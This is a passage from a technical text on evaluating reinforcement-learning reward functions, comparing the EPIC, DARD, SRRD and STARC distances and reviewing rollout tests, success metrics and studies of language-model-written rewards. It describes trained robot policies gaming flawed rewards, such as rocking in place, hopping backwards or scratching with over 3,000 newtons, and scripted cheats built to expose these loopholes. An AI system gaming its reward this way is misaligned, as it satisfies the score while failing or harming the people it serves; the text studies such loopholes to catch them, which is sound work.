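Using a reference reward only partly makes up for not having the true reward, because the distance between two rewards is symmetric. If the new reward penalizes jerky motion and the reference doesn't, the new reward may be closer to the designer's intent, but the penalty still increases its distance from the reference. The evaluator has to examine the transitions where the two disagree and decide which reward is right.

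Even without a true reward, a designer can check terms added to guide learning by computing the distance between the reward with those terms and the reward without them. Harmless shaping gives a distance of 0, apart from sampling error. A penalty on every lane change, like the one in the driving study, would give a positive distance as long as the coverage included lane changes. The designer would then know that the term changes the task as well as the speed of learning.

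## Distances that take account of what the environment allows

EPIC's canonical form includes rewards for impossible moves in its averages. A handwritten reward usually gives those moves sensible values because the same formula covers every case. A learned reward's values for impossible moves are guesses, and those guesses affect the canonical value of every ordinary move.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* tests EPIC on a reward that is correct, apart from shaping, for possible moves and random for impossible ones. No agent can encounter the random values, and agents trained on this reward did as well as agents trained on a version without them. EPIC still gave it a distance of 0.64 from the true reward in one environment and 0.53 in another, on a scale where unrelated rewards are 0.71 apart.

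### Averaging over possible moves

The same paper proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which changes the canonical form to

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

$A$ is a random action, $S'$ is a state it can lead to from $s$, and $S''$ is a state it can lead to from $s'$. EPIC has the same four terms but draws the next states whether or not they are reachable. Shaping still cancels in DARD because the first two averages replace the potentials of $s$ and $s'$ with those of $S'$ and $S''$, and the last average removes these. DARD then converts the correlation of the two canonical rewards into a distance, as EPIC does.

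The last average still includes some impossible moves, because it includes moves from a neighbour of $s$ to a neighbour of $s'$. If each action moves an agent one square on a grid, these moves cover at most three squares, while EPIC includes moves across the whole map.

DARD needs a transition model to predict the next state after each action. The researchers tested DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and the model assumed that each ball kept its velocity. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target, and the simulator served as the model. The table shows how far two learned rewards are from the true reward in each simulation, with coverage from random actions.

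| Learned reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of agents trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, from reward values | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, from comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, from reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC rated two good rewards as almost unrelated to the true reward. In Reacher, it rated the worse of two rewards as closer to the true one. DARD ranked each pair correctly, and did so again when the coverage distribution came from an expert.

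The size of EPIC's error in Bouncing Balls is probably not typical, because the researchers deliberately gave the reward models input features that behave badly on impossible moves. In Reacher, DARD's distance rose only from 0.050 to 0.064 while the return fell by more than half, so the distances were useful for ranking the reward functions but not for judging how much worse one was than another.

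A learned transition model can replace the simulator, but an inaccurate one can make a reward look better than it is. In Bouncing Balls, using a learned model changed the distances by at most 0.002. In Reacher with expert coverage, the distances fell from 0.184 to 0.143 and from 0.251 to 0.210, because small errors in the predicted states had a large effect on the rewards.

DARD also works poorly when all moves from a state earn nearly the same reward. A robot that acts many times per second moves only slightly on each step, so a reward based on its distance from a goal hardly differs between actions. When DARD subtracts the local average, it removes most of the signal and leaves the noise.

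### When only a log of rewards is available

Both distances assume that the evaluator can get the reward for any move. Sometimes the evaluator has only a log of the moves that some agents made and the reward for each. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, but where an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves.

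If some rewards are missing, the averages are wrong, so the shaping no longer cancels. Nyanhongo and colleagues showed this using eight states and a constant reward of 1 plus random shaping, for which the canonical value should be 0. EPIC returned 0 when the log contained every move. Its results had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the moves were missing, and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

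Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), keeps DARD's averages over the states that follow $s$ and $s'$. It replaces DARD's last average with one over all the moves in the log, so that the canonical form also reflects distant parts of the environment. This replacement leaves some potentials uncancelled, and four further terms remove them. Let $\bar R(X,Y)$ be the average reward, over random actions, for moves from $X$ to $Y$. The canonical form is then

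$$\begin{aligned}C(R)(s,a,s')={}&R(s,a,s')-\bar R(s,S_2)+\gamma\big[\bar R(s',S_1)-\bar R(S_3,S_4)\big]\\&+\gamma\big[\bar R(S_3,S_6)-\bar R(S_2,S_6)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\bar R(S_1,S_5)-\bar R(S_4,S_5)\big]\end{aligned}$$

| Symbol | States it stands for |
|---|---|
| $S_1$, $S_2$ | States that follow $s'$ and $s$ |
| $S_3$, $S_4$ | Start states and end states of all moves in the log |
| $S_5$, $S_6$ | States that follow $S_1$ and $S_2$ |

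Only $\bar R(S_3,S_6)$ and $\bar R(S_4,S_5)$ pair states that may have no move between them. Even in these two terms, some of the rewards come from the log, because $S_3$ contains all of $S_2$ and $S_4$ contains all of $S_1$.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on the effect of leftover shaping. If $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward, the bounds are $M/Z$ for EPIC, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/3Z$ for SRRD. These bounds are weaker evidence than they appear, because the proof allows the same worst-case leftover shaping, $2M$, for all three measures. It then divides by the largest value the canonical reward could take, which is greater for SRRD only because more terms remain in its formula.

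The experiments are more convincing. On a 20-by-20 grid and in a version of Bouncing Balls, the researchers drew samples from pairs of equivalent rewards, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD approached 0 with fewer sampled moves than DARD or EPIC needed. When agents could move only to adjacent squares, the samples covered less than 10% of the conceivable moves, and EPIC did barely better than correlating the rewards directly, without first converting them to a canonical form.

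They also used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from, by finding the rewards of known origin most similar to it. They tested four kinds of reward in each of seven domains, from games to hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24, though often by only a few percentage points. Recognising an agent is a different task from checking a designer's intent, but both require ignoring shaping.

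SRRD's advantage depends on shaping being the main difference between the rewards. When the researchers added random noise up to five times the largest reward, all the measures did about as badly as the plain correlation. SRRD also takes more computation than EPIC. With batches of 100, it needs about a million reward values, while EPIC needs about 10,000.

### STARC

DARD and SRRD change how an evaluator removes shaping but do not remove redistribution over next states. The two rewards for the sticking door, which give 6 for opposite outcomes of a push, rank all policies identically as long as the door opens half the time. A measure designed for that building should therefore assign them a distance of 0. The STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) measures of Skalse and colleagues do this in three steps.

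The first step puts each reward in a canonical form that removes both shaping and redistribution. The most practical version is value-adjusted levelling. The evaluator picks any fixed policy $\pi$, such as choosing actions at random, and estimates its value $V^\pi$ from each state under the reward. The canonical reward is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

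where $\tau(s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next states. The result measures how much the agent gains by taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. Shaping changes $V^\pi(s)$ by exactly minus the potential of $s$, so it cancels. The average over next states removes redistribution, and with it any influence of impossible moves.

Next, the evaluator divides each canonical reward by its size, unless it is zero everywhere. The size can be the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares, or the L1 norm, which is the sum of absolute values. This removes differences of scale. The last step measures how far apart the results are:

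$$d(R_1,R_2)=m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the norm that sets the scale and $m$ is the distance, which can use the same norm. If both use the L2 norm, the distance is 0 between identical rewards, about 1.41 between uncorrelated ones and 2 between opposite ones.

Suppose the delivery robot makes a single choice between pushing the sticking door to B and entering C for a reward of 1. The run then ends, whether or not the door opened. If the fixed policy chooses by coin toss, each action's canonical value is its average reward minus the average over both actions.

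| Door and reward | Average for pushing | Canonical, push | Canonical, enter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens 50% of the time, 6 if it opens | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Opens 50% of the time, 6 if it stays shut | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Opens 90% of the time, 6 if it opens | 5.4 | 2.2 | −2.2 |
| Opens 90% of the time, 6 if it stays shut | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

While the door sticks, the distance is 0. After someone oils the hinge, the two rewards lead to opposite actions, and the distance rises to its maximum of 2.

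### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and his co-authors judge a distance by whether it bounds the harm from using the wrong reward. Suppose training under $R_2$ moves an agent from policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$, whose expected return under $R_2$ is at least as high. The regret is the resulting drop in expected return under $R_1$. They measure it relative to the range $\Delta_1$, the difference between the best and worst expected returns that any policy can achieve under $R_1$.

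A distance is sound if a small value guarantees a small loss. Formally, there is a constant $U$ such that, for all rewards and all policies with $G_2(\pi_2)\ge G_2(\pi_1)$,

$$G_1(\pi_1)-G_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\Delta_1\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

where $G_i(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ under $R_i$. A distance is complete if a large value always reflects a possible large loss. There must be a constant $L>0$ such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with $G_2(\pi_2)\ge G_2(\pi_1)$ satisfies

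$$G_1(\pi_1)-G_1(\pi_2)\ge L\,\Delta_1\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

Completeness also requires a distance of 0 between any two rewards that are both indifferent among all policies.

These definitions cover every pair of policies, whereas EPIC's original bound covers only optimal ones. This matters in the two-state example, where reward A is given for being in y and reward C for changing state. An agent that starts in x and follows the best policy for C loses 4.7 of a possible 10 under A. Two other policies both have a return of 1 under C. One goes to y and stays there, which is ideal under A. The other moves to y on about one step in 18 and comes straight back, for a return of about 0.5 under A. An agent that drifted from the first of these to the second would lose 95% of the range of returns under A, but its return under C would not change.

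Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC measure is both sound and complete. To prove soundness, they first show that if two standardised rewards are close, every policy has nearly the same return under both. If the returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$, a policy with a higher return than another under $R_2$ can be worse than it under $R_1$ by at most $2\varepsilon$. They prove completeness geometrically, representing each policy by how often it visits each transition and each reward by the direction in which returns increase. If two rewards point in different directions, some pair of policies has equal returns under one and different returns under the other, and the difference grows with the angle between the rewards.

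Two rewards have a STARC distance of 0 exactly when they rank all policies identically in the given environment. By Skalse and Abate's theorem, rewards with the same ranking differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. The canonical form removes differences due to shaping and redistribution, and the normalisation removes differences in scale, so the standardised rewards are identical and the distance between them is 0. Conversely, if the standardised rewards are identical, the originals can differ only in those three ways, so their rankings match.

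The two bounds also determine the distance up to constant factors. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two sound and complete distances. The worst possible regret, as a share of the range, is at least $L_1d_1$ and at most $U_2d_2$, so

$$d_1\le\frac{U_2}{L_1}\,d_2$$

The same argument with the roles reversed gives a bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a substantial improvement on STARC. This is true of the guarantees but too strong as a practical claim, because the constants may be large and two equivalent distances can still rank the same rewards differently.

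### Why EPIC's regret bound is not enough

EPIC has a regret bound but is not sound. The bound multiplies the distance by the size of the reward, and a reward can contain large values that don't affect which policy is better. Suppose the robot faces the same decision at the sticking door, which opens half the time, but entering C now gives a reward of 0.

| Reward | Door opens | Door stays shut | Average for pushing |
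|---|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | −99 | 1 |
| Second | 99 | −101 | −1 |

The first reward favours pushing the door, and the second favours entering C. If the coverage data comes from a robot that chooses between these two actions by coin toss, the EPIC distance between the rewards is only 0.007, while the STARC distance is 2. The EPIC distance is small because the difference of 200 between the two outcomes dominates the correlation.

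EPIC's bound holds here because a robot that follows the wrong reward loses only 1, which is small compared with rewards of about 100. But 1 is also the whole difference in reward between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs of reward functions exist in any environment, with a distance arbitrarily close to 0 and the maximum regret.

EPIC is not complete either, since it assigns a positive distance to the two original rewards for the sticking door even though they rank all policies identically. DARD has a similar weakness despite its transition model. In an environment with three states, where every action leads to the next state in a fixed cycle, two rewards can both be 0 on all possible moves and still have a positive DARD distance, because the metric's last average includes impossible moves. DARD also has no proven regret bound.

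### Tests on random environments and a robot arm

Skalse and colleagues tested whether the theory matters in practice by generating 192 random environments with 32 states and four actions. In each, they created 16 pairs of random rewards and blended one reward of each pair into the other in 16 steps, so that some comparisons involved similar rewards. This gave 49,152 pairs. For each pair, they computed the regret of following one reward's optimal policy under the other, as a share of the range, and averaged the two directions. They correlated this regret with 223 measures.

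| Canonical form | Correlation with regret, L2 norms | Correlation with regret, best norms |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| Value adjustment without the average over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| STARC, value-adjusted levelling | 0.856 | 0.873 |

With the same norms, STARC clearly did better, and its canonical form beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations of norms. Changing both of STARC's norms from L2 to L1 raised its correlation from 0.856 to 0.873.

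But the norms mattered almost as much as the canonical form. With its best norms, DARD slightly outperformed the L2 version of STARC, and the highest score came from a measure that removes only shaping. That measure weighted each move by its probability, which gives impossible moves no weight and probably partly substitutes for averaging over next states. Among normalised STARC measures, the correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, even though they all have the same theoretical guarantees.

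The test also favored STARC because each next state received its own random reward, so redistribution accounted for much of the difference between rewards. Rewards that people write tend to vary more regularly, so STARC's lead over the other measures could be smaller for them.

In continuous environments, the evaluator has to estimate the values $V^\pi$ and the norms from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher with the L2 norm, comparing four rewards with the true one.

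| Reward compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a less important second target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The distances are in the expected order, but the first should have been 0 and the last 2. The researchers attribute the discrepancies to noise in the estimates. Independent errors in two canonical rewards make them look less related than they are, which would raise small distances and lower large ones towards 1.41.

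An evaluator therefore can't take an estimate of 0.90 as a sign of a bad reward. The evaluator can get a baseline by adding random shaping to the reference reward and measuring the distance between the two versions. Only distances clearly above this baseline indicate a real difference.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that estimating $V^\pi$ in a large environment means training a neural network for each reward, which can take about as much work as the policy training that distances are supposed to avoid. The objection is partly valid, but the policy stays fixed, so the network doesn't have to be updated for an improving policy. The evaluator also doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because sampled transitions are enough.

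### What the dynamics can hide

Taking the environment's dynamics into account makes a distance more accurate in that environment, because it discards differences that can't affect any policy. Some of those differences may still reflect what the designer wants. A designer who wants the robot in room B would reject a reward function that rewards the robot when the door stays shut, but in the building with the sticking door, STARC doesn't distinguish that function from the intended one.

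A STARC distance can still reflect preferences that the best policy never has to act on. For the delivery robot with three open rooms, the STARC distance with L2 norms between the correct reward and the faulty one that swaps the values of B and C is 1.11. If B and C are locked during the comparison, the distance falls to 0.

Skalse and colleagues reply that the evaluator should use the dynamics of the environment where the agent will work. This is the right choice if those dynamics are known. Otherwise, the evaluator could compute the distance for several plausible versions, such as a stiff door, an oiled door and a locked one, and give the most weight to the largest result. EPIC doesn't require such a list, but it raises false alarms about differences that never matter.

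### Choosing a distance

The choice depends mainly on which reward values the evaluator can trust and how stable the environment is.

| Situation | Suitable distance | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rewards, and the environment may change | EPIC | Check for large terms that average out |
| Learned rewards, a good one-step model and stable dynamics | DARD | Avoid it if all the moves from a state earn similar rewards |
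| A fixed log with few of the possible moves | SRRD | Expect little benefit if the rewards differ by more than shaping |
| Samples from the environment where the agent will work, and time to estimate values | STARC with L1 norms | Measure a shaped copy as a baseline |

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a single kind of evaluation is often insufficient, and the same applies to distances. If both rewards give reliable values for impossible moves, it is useful to compute both EPIC and STARC because they err in different ways. A large EPIC distance with a small STARC distance points to differences that don't matter in the present environment. The evaluator can list the moves responsible and ask whether a new door, a different floor or a repaired hinge would make them matter. A small EPIC distance with a large STARC distance suggests that large values that don't affect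 the ranking are hiding a real disagreement, as at the sticking door. The evaluator should then average each reward over the possible outcomes of an action before comparing them.

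## Training a policy and judging both whether and how it did the task

Reward distances need a second reward for comparison, and they don't show how an agent would behave. The rollout method trains a policy on the reward under test so that a person can watch the resulting behavior. This takes much more compute than calculating a reward distance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used about 2,200 hours of GPU time on 93 reward searches for a simulated humanoid, or roughly 35 minutes per trained policy.

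### The rollout method and its two errors

A careful version of the method has six steps:

1. Before training, write down what counts as completing the task and which ways of completing it are unacceptable.
2. Train several policies on the reward, with different random seeds and preferably with more than one algorithm.
3. Run each policy many times from varied start states.
4. Score whether each run completed the task.
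5. Score how each run went about it, using separate measures.
6. Compute the return of each run under the reward, and the return of a run known to be good from the same start state.

A small number of runs gives little evidence about which of two policies is better. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of one policy that succeeds in 13 of 20 attempts and another that succeeds in 14 of 20. If every success rate was equally plausible before the runs, the chance that the second policy has the higher true success rate is only about 63%.

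Gleave and colleagues describe two errors that remain even with many runs. One is a false negative, in which the evaluator blames a good reward for a failure of training. An evaluator could make this error with the Lunar Lander reward given only for safe landings, which agents rarely achieved. Different algorithms can also fail on different rewards, as the Hungry Thirsty experiments showed.

The sixth step helps tell a bad reward from bad training. If the good run has a higher return than the trained policy's runs, the learner missed behaviour that the reward favours. This is the case on Lunar Lander, where any safe landing outscores any crash. If the trained policy has the higher return but a person still prefers the good run, the reward is at fault. P25's reward, for example, favoured staying at the water over a long walk to the food.

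The expert's return has to be compared with that of a policy trained on the reward. Some early versions of a method in the *Bird's-Eye View* study checked only that each candidate reward gave an expert a higher return than a random policy. The check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, and the researchers dropped it.

A bad reward can pass the test as a false positive because its best policy happens to look right, as with the delivery robot's faulty reward, which swaps the values of rooms B and C. In other cases, which are easier to fix, the bad behaviour does occur during the test, but the evaluator misses it because the metric counts it as success or the video doesn't show it.

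### What exactly counts as success

Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, has a success metric separate from its reward. *Meta-World* (2019) explains that reward values don't directly indicate how successful a policy is, and typically bases success on the distance between an object and its goal. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) spells out the rule. With the object at $o_t$, the goal at $g$ and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, an episode succeeds if

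$$\lVert o_t-g\rVert_2<\epsilon\quad\text{for at least one step } t$$

Suppose the task is to push a puck to a mark within 500 steps. The table applies this rule and two alternatives to three invented episodes.

| Episode | At any step | At the final step | Share of steps at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm hits the puck, which slides over the mark for 10 steps | Success | Failure | 2% |
| The arm places the puck at step 400 and leaves it there | Success | Success | 20% |
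| The arm holds the puck on the mark for 300 steps, then knocks it away | Success | Failure | 60% |

Researchers define success differently, sometimes on the same benchmark. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts briefly lifting an object as success, while *Chunking the Critic* (2025) requires success at the last step of a Meta-World episode, so their success rates are not comparable. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) reports all three measures, which is better practice because reaching a pose for a moment is much easier than holding it.

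The effect can be large. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, examined 47 runs in which a benchmark had judged that a robot successfully put two mugs on two plates. When they repeated the runs and let the robot continue for one more second, the goal held for the whole second in only 16. In one run, the mug had touched its plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again. Some of the other runs may have ended well after a brief lapse, but the benchmark had stopped them too early for anyone to know.

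The same task also produced the opposite error. The benchmark required the centre of each mug to be within 30 mm of the centre of its plate. Another policy failed this test in five of its 50 runs, each time by less than 4 mm, although both mugs were resting on their plates. Counting those runs as successes raises the policy's score from 90% to 100%.

Mensah and Kress-Gazit found these runs with a signed margin, which is positive if a run meets a requirement and negative if it doesn't. For the mugs, one margin is 30 mm minus the distance between the centres. If a run has to meet several requirements throughout the last $k$ steps, its score is the smallest margin:

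$$\rho=\min_{T-k\le t\le T}\ \min_i\ m_i(t)$$

Here $m_i(t)$ is the margin for requirement $i$ at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. An evaluator who can watch only a few videos should start with the runs whose margins are near zero.

These experiments tested robot policies, not reward functions. But automatic searches for reward functions use the same kind of metric to choose which rewards to keep. If a search uses Meta-World's rule, a reward that trains the arm to knock the puck across the mark can score higher than one that trains it to place the puck carefully.

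### Rewards written by language models

The *Bird's-Eye View* study, from October 2026, tested such searches and then asked people about the results. Its Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD) compared six published methods: Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, R*, CARD and RDA. In each round, a language model wrote eight candidate rewards without seeing the reference reward, and the researchers' program trained a policy on each. The method then picked a winner and gave the model feedback for the next round. Each search trained 40 policies over five rounds, except with CARD, which trained only four.

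Most of the methods chose the best candidates by the reference reward or, on Meta-World, by the success flag. RDA instead showed 20 video frames to a vision-language model, which takes images and text, and asked it how fully the policy had completed the task.

The 21 tasks came from four benchmarks. Ten were Meta-World tasks, and five were standard control tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. Four came from Assistax, where a robot arm helps a person eat or scratch an itch, for example, and two came from HumanoidBench, where a humanoid has to walk or crawl. REvolve scored best on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA scored best, and the other methods differed little. The researchers also built two new methods by adding a few simple choices to RDA, and these scored even higher overall.

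Two of the researchers then rated 257 clips of trained policies on two five-point scales. Completion measured how fully the robot achieved the task, and naturalness measured how closely its way of doing so matched what the rater expected. The raters saw the clips in random order with the source hidden. They rated the MuJoCo clips only for completion.

| Benchmark | Clips | Rank correlation of completion ratings with benchmark score | 95% interval | Mean benchmark score | Mean completion rating |
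|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The last two columns, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, suggest that the low correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench have different causes. On Assistax, people gave higher scores than the benchmark did. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place, so the raters lacked information that the benchmark score used. On HumanoidBench, people gave much lower scores than the benchmark did, because they could see that the robot was not really walking or crawling. The benchmark score there was the reference reward, which gives credit for an upright posture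 and forward speed. An evaluator could not tell from a low correlation alone whether to fix the video or the reward.

### How far the two raters agreed

Both raters saw some of the same clips. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.83 for completion, across 24 clips, and 0.54 for naturalness, across 17. It is plausible that people agree more about whether a robot did a task than about whether it did it properly, but these samples are small. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for naturalness runs from about 0.1 to 0.8 and overlaps with the one for completion.

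Raters disagree partly because each rater is inconsistent. When raters saw a clip again without warning, their two naturalness ratings correlated at 0.71, compared with 0.91 for their completion ratings. This inconsistency probably limits how closely different raters can agree on naturalness.

Completion and naturalness ratings were also strongly correlated (0.83 across the 214 clips with both ratings), so asking about naturalness added little for most clips. But of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 (15%) had low naturalness ratings, and an evaluator who had asked only about completion would have approved all 11.

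The study is limited because both raters were authors who knew its purpose and knew the tasks better than most people would. They argue that most people would agree with them about the unnatural behaviour. This is easy to believe for a humanoid that flails its arms as it moves, but less so for the robot arms, where the raters were highly confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax.

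The vision-language model judged the best policies less accurately. On high-scoring clips, its completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets less reliable guidance as its policies improve.

### What two scripted policies prove

Of the 67 trained HumanoidBench policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. On its own, this is limited evidence of a fault in the reference reward, because nearly every policy looked unnatural however much reward it earned. Of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench, 70 were the lowest possible. The policies had also learned from rewards that a language model wrote, so their odd gaits could have come from those rewards or from the learning algorithm.

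The researchers ruled out both explanations by writing two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned reference reward comparable to that of the nine trained policies, with no training and no other reward involved. The high scores must therefore come from the reference reward itself.

The formulas in *HumanoidBench* (2024) help to explain how. The reward per step for crawling is

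$$R=\text{tunnel}\times(0.1\,e+0.25\,h+0.25\,o+0.4\,v)$$

where the first factor is 1 inside the tunnel and 0 outside. The other terms measure low effort ($e$), body height ($h$), orientation ($o$) and forward speed ($v$), each with a maximum of 1. The speed term reaches 1 at 1 m/s and falls to about 0 when the robot is still. It never goes below 0, so moving backwards costs nothing. The table gives approximate rewards for ideal versions of three behaviours.

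| Behaviour in the tunnel | Reward per step | Return over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a crawling posture without moving | 0.6 | 600 |
| Rocking, with half the steps forwards at 1 m/s | 0.8 | 800 |
| Crawling forwards at 1 m/s | 1.0 | 1,000 |

The benchmark counts a return of 700 as success, so a robot that rocks well enough can pass without going anywhere. Even the motionless robot earns 86% of that return. This is the same error as rewarding steps towards a maze's exit without penalizing steps away from it.

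The crawling reward ranks the three behaviours correctly, but it gives rocking in place 80% of the reward for crawling, and few designers would value rocking that highly. The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter whenever an agent has to choose between a safe behaviour and an uncertain attempt at a better one. A robot that can't yet crawl reliably may earn more reward by rocking.

The walking reward multiplies terms for head height, an upright torso, low effort and forward speed. None of these terms concerns the legs, so hopping can score as high as walking. It is harder to explain why the robot can also score well while facing backwards. According to the published description, speed is measured in the direction the robot faces, so a robot hopping backwards would earn almost nothing. The code probably measures speed along a fixed direction. Checking only the written description would miss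 this loophole, but running a scripted policy reveals it in minutes.

A scripted policy can show that a reward gives a high score to a bad behaviour, but not how often training would produce that behaviour. This test takes little work for any reward, because the evaluator only has to think of a cheat, script it and compute its return.

### A scratch with a thousand times the intended force

In the worst case from the study, a policy trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) specifies a force of 3 newtons for this task. Its simulator uses rigid bodies, so the peak force may be higher than it would be on soft skin, but no plausible correction would reduce it to an acceptable level.

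Their published formula limits how much a violent press can cost. Apart from a control cost, the robot earns up to 1 per step for being at the target, plus a scratching term when it is close:

$$4\times\frac{v}{v^*}e^{-v/v^*}\times\frac{f}{f^*}e^{-f/f^*}$$

Here $v$ and $f$ are the speed and the force, and $v^*$ and $f^*$ are their targets. The term peaks at $4/e^2$, or about 0.54, when both are on target. At 3,000 newtons it is practically 0, the same as when the robot doesn't touch the patient. A robot that presses that hard for one step therefore loses at most 0.54 out of 1.54, and it can earn full reward again on the next step.

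Assistax also has a separate preference reward for how the robot treats the person, and the policy scored poorly on it, which is a good reason to measure manner separately. But the force part of this reward has a similar weakness. It is highest between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons and falls almost to zero by 10, so an overly firm scratch can score about the same as an injury. An evaluator also needs to record the highest force in each run and set a limit that no run may exceed.

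### Closer to the reference reward, or just better at the task

The *Bird's-Eye View* study also measured whether the rewards themselves became more like the reference reward as the language model revised them. It computed the EPIC distance, which ignores shaping and scale, between the reference and the best reward from each round. The comparison covered Eureka, RDA, CARD and a method designed for the racing game Gran Turismo, on the ten Meta-World tasks and four MuJoCo tasks.

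The rewards were fairly close to the reference from the start. On Meta-World, the distances averaged about 0.2 for three of the methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. A distance of 0.2 means a correlation of 0.92. On MuJoCo, the distances were between 0.3 and 0.45.

Revision rarely reduced the distance from the reference. On Meta-World, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in one of 40 combinations of method and task, about as many as chance would produce, and rose significantly in ten. On MuJoCo, only CARD moved closer to the reference, while two methods moved further away and one stayed at the same distance.

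Closeness didn't predict the benchmark score either. If it did, the correlation between distance and score would be clearly negative. It was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

This seems to contradict Gleave and colleagues, whose distances separated good rewards from bad ones in a maze, but differences between the two experiments could explain it. The maze rewards ranged from nearly perfect to worse than an unrelated reward, while the searches had already discarded their failures, leaving a narrow range in which to find a correlation. Many of the Meta-World tasks were also easy enough for most methods to solve, so differences in score there are partly noise. Finally, the maze experiment measured return under the true reward, whereas Meta-World's flag only records whether the object ever reached its goal.

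The choice of transitions also matters. The researchers took theirs from a competent policy, such as Meta-World's scripted expert. A beginner spends most of its training in situations that an expert never enters, so two rewards that agree about expert behaviour can guide a beginner quite differently. An expert also doesn't slam into the table or rock in place, so the analysis barely tests whether the rewards agree on bad behaviour, which is what an evaluator most needs to check. The Mirage reward had a distance of almost 0 when measured on expert transitions, but the agents trained on it still performed badly.

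Even a perfect measurement of distance from the reference reward can mislead if that reward can be gamed, because a reward that copied HumanoidBench's loophole would count as closer than one that closed it. The rise in distance during the searches could be an improvement, a deterioration or a harmless change of method. The study can't settle which, because its EPIC analysis left out HumanoidBench and Assistax, the two benchmarks where the raters found the worst behaviour.

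Agreement with Meta-World's reference rewards is little evidence about how a task was done. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), the designers wanted a standard algorithm to reach a high success rate with these rewards, and wanted the rewards to be "minimally opinionated" about how the arm moves. Those goals are sensible for a benchmark of learning algorithms.

An evaluator can learn more from the same calculation if its coverage also includes runs of scripted cheats and runs by agents trained on the new reward.

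### Scoring manner separately from completion

If a single score combines whether a policy completed the task with how it did so, a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. Two separate scores show how many of the successes are acceptable. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored robot policies this way on two existing benchmarks, without changing the tasks. It checked for up to eight kinds of fault, including excessive contact force, knocking other objects and tilting a held object too far. On the first benchmark, fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs, but each broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. On the second, each policy broke a safety rule in 38% to 56% of its successful runs.

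Such percentages depend heavily on the limits chosen. Fan and colleagues count moving a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm as a violation, which is strict for a kitchen. In another test, Mensah and Kress-Gazit set a contact limit of 140 newtons, and 42 of one policy's 49 successful runs exceeded it, all while pressing a stove button. When they allowed brief peaks of up to 280 newtons, only 15 did. The evaluator should therefore fix the limits before seeing any results, base them on something outside the experiment such as a safety standard, and report how far each run went over. Fan and colleagues measure the excess as

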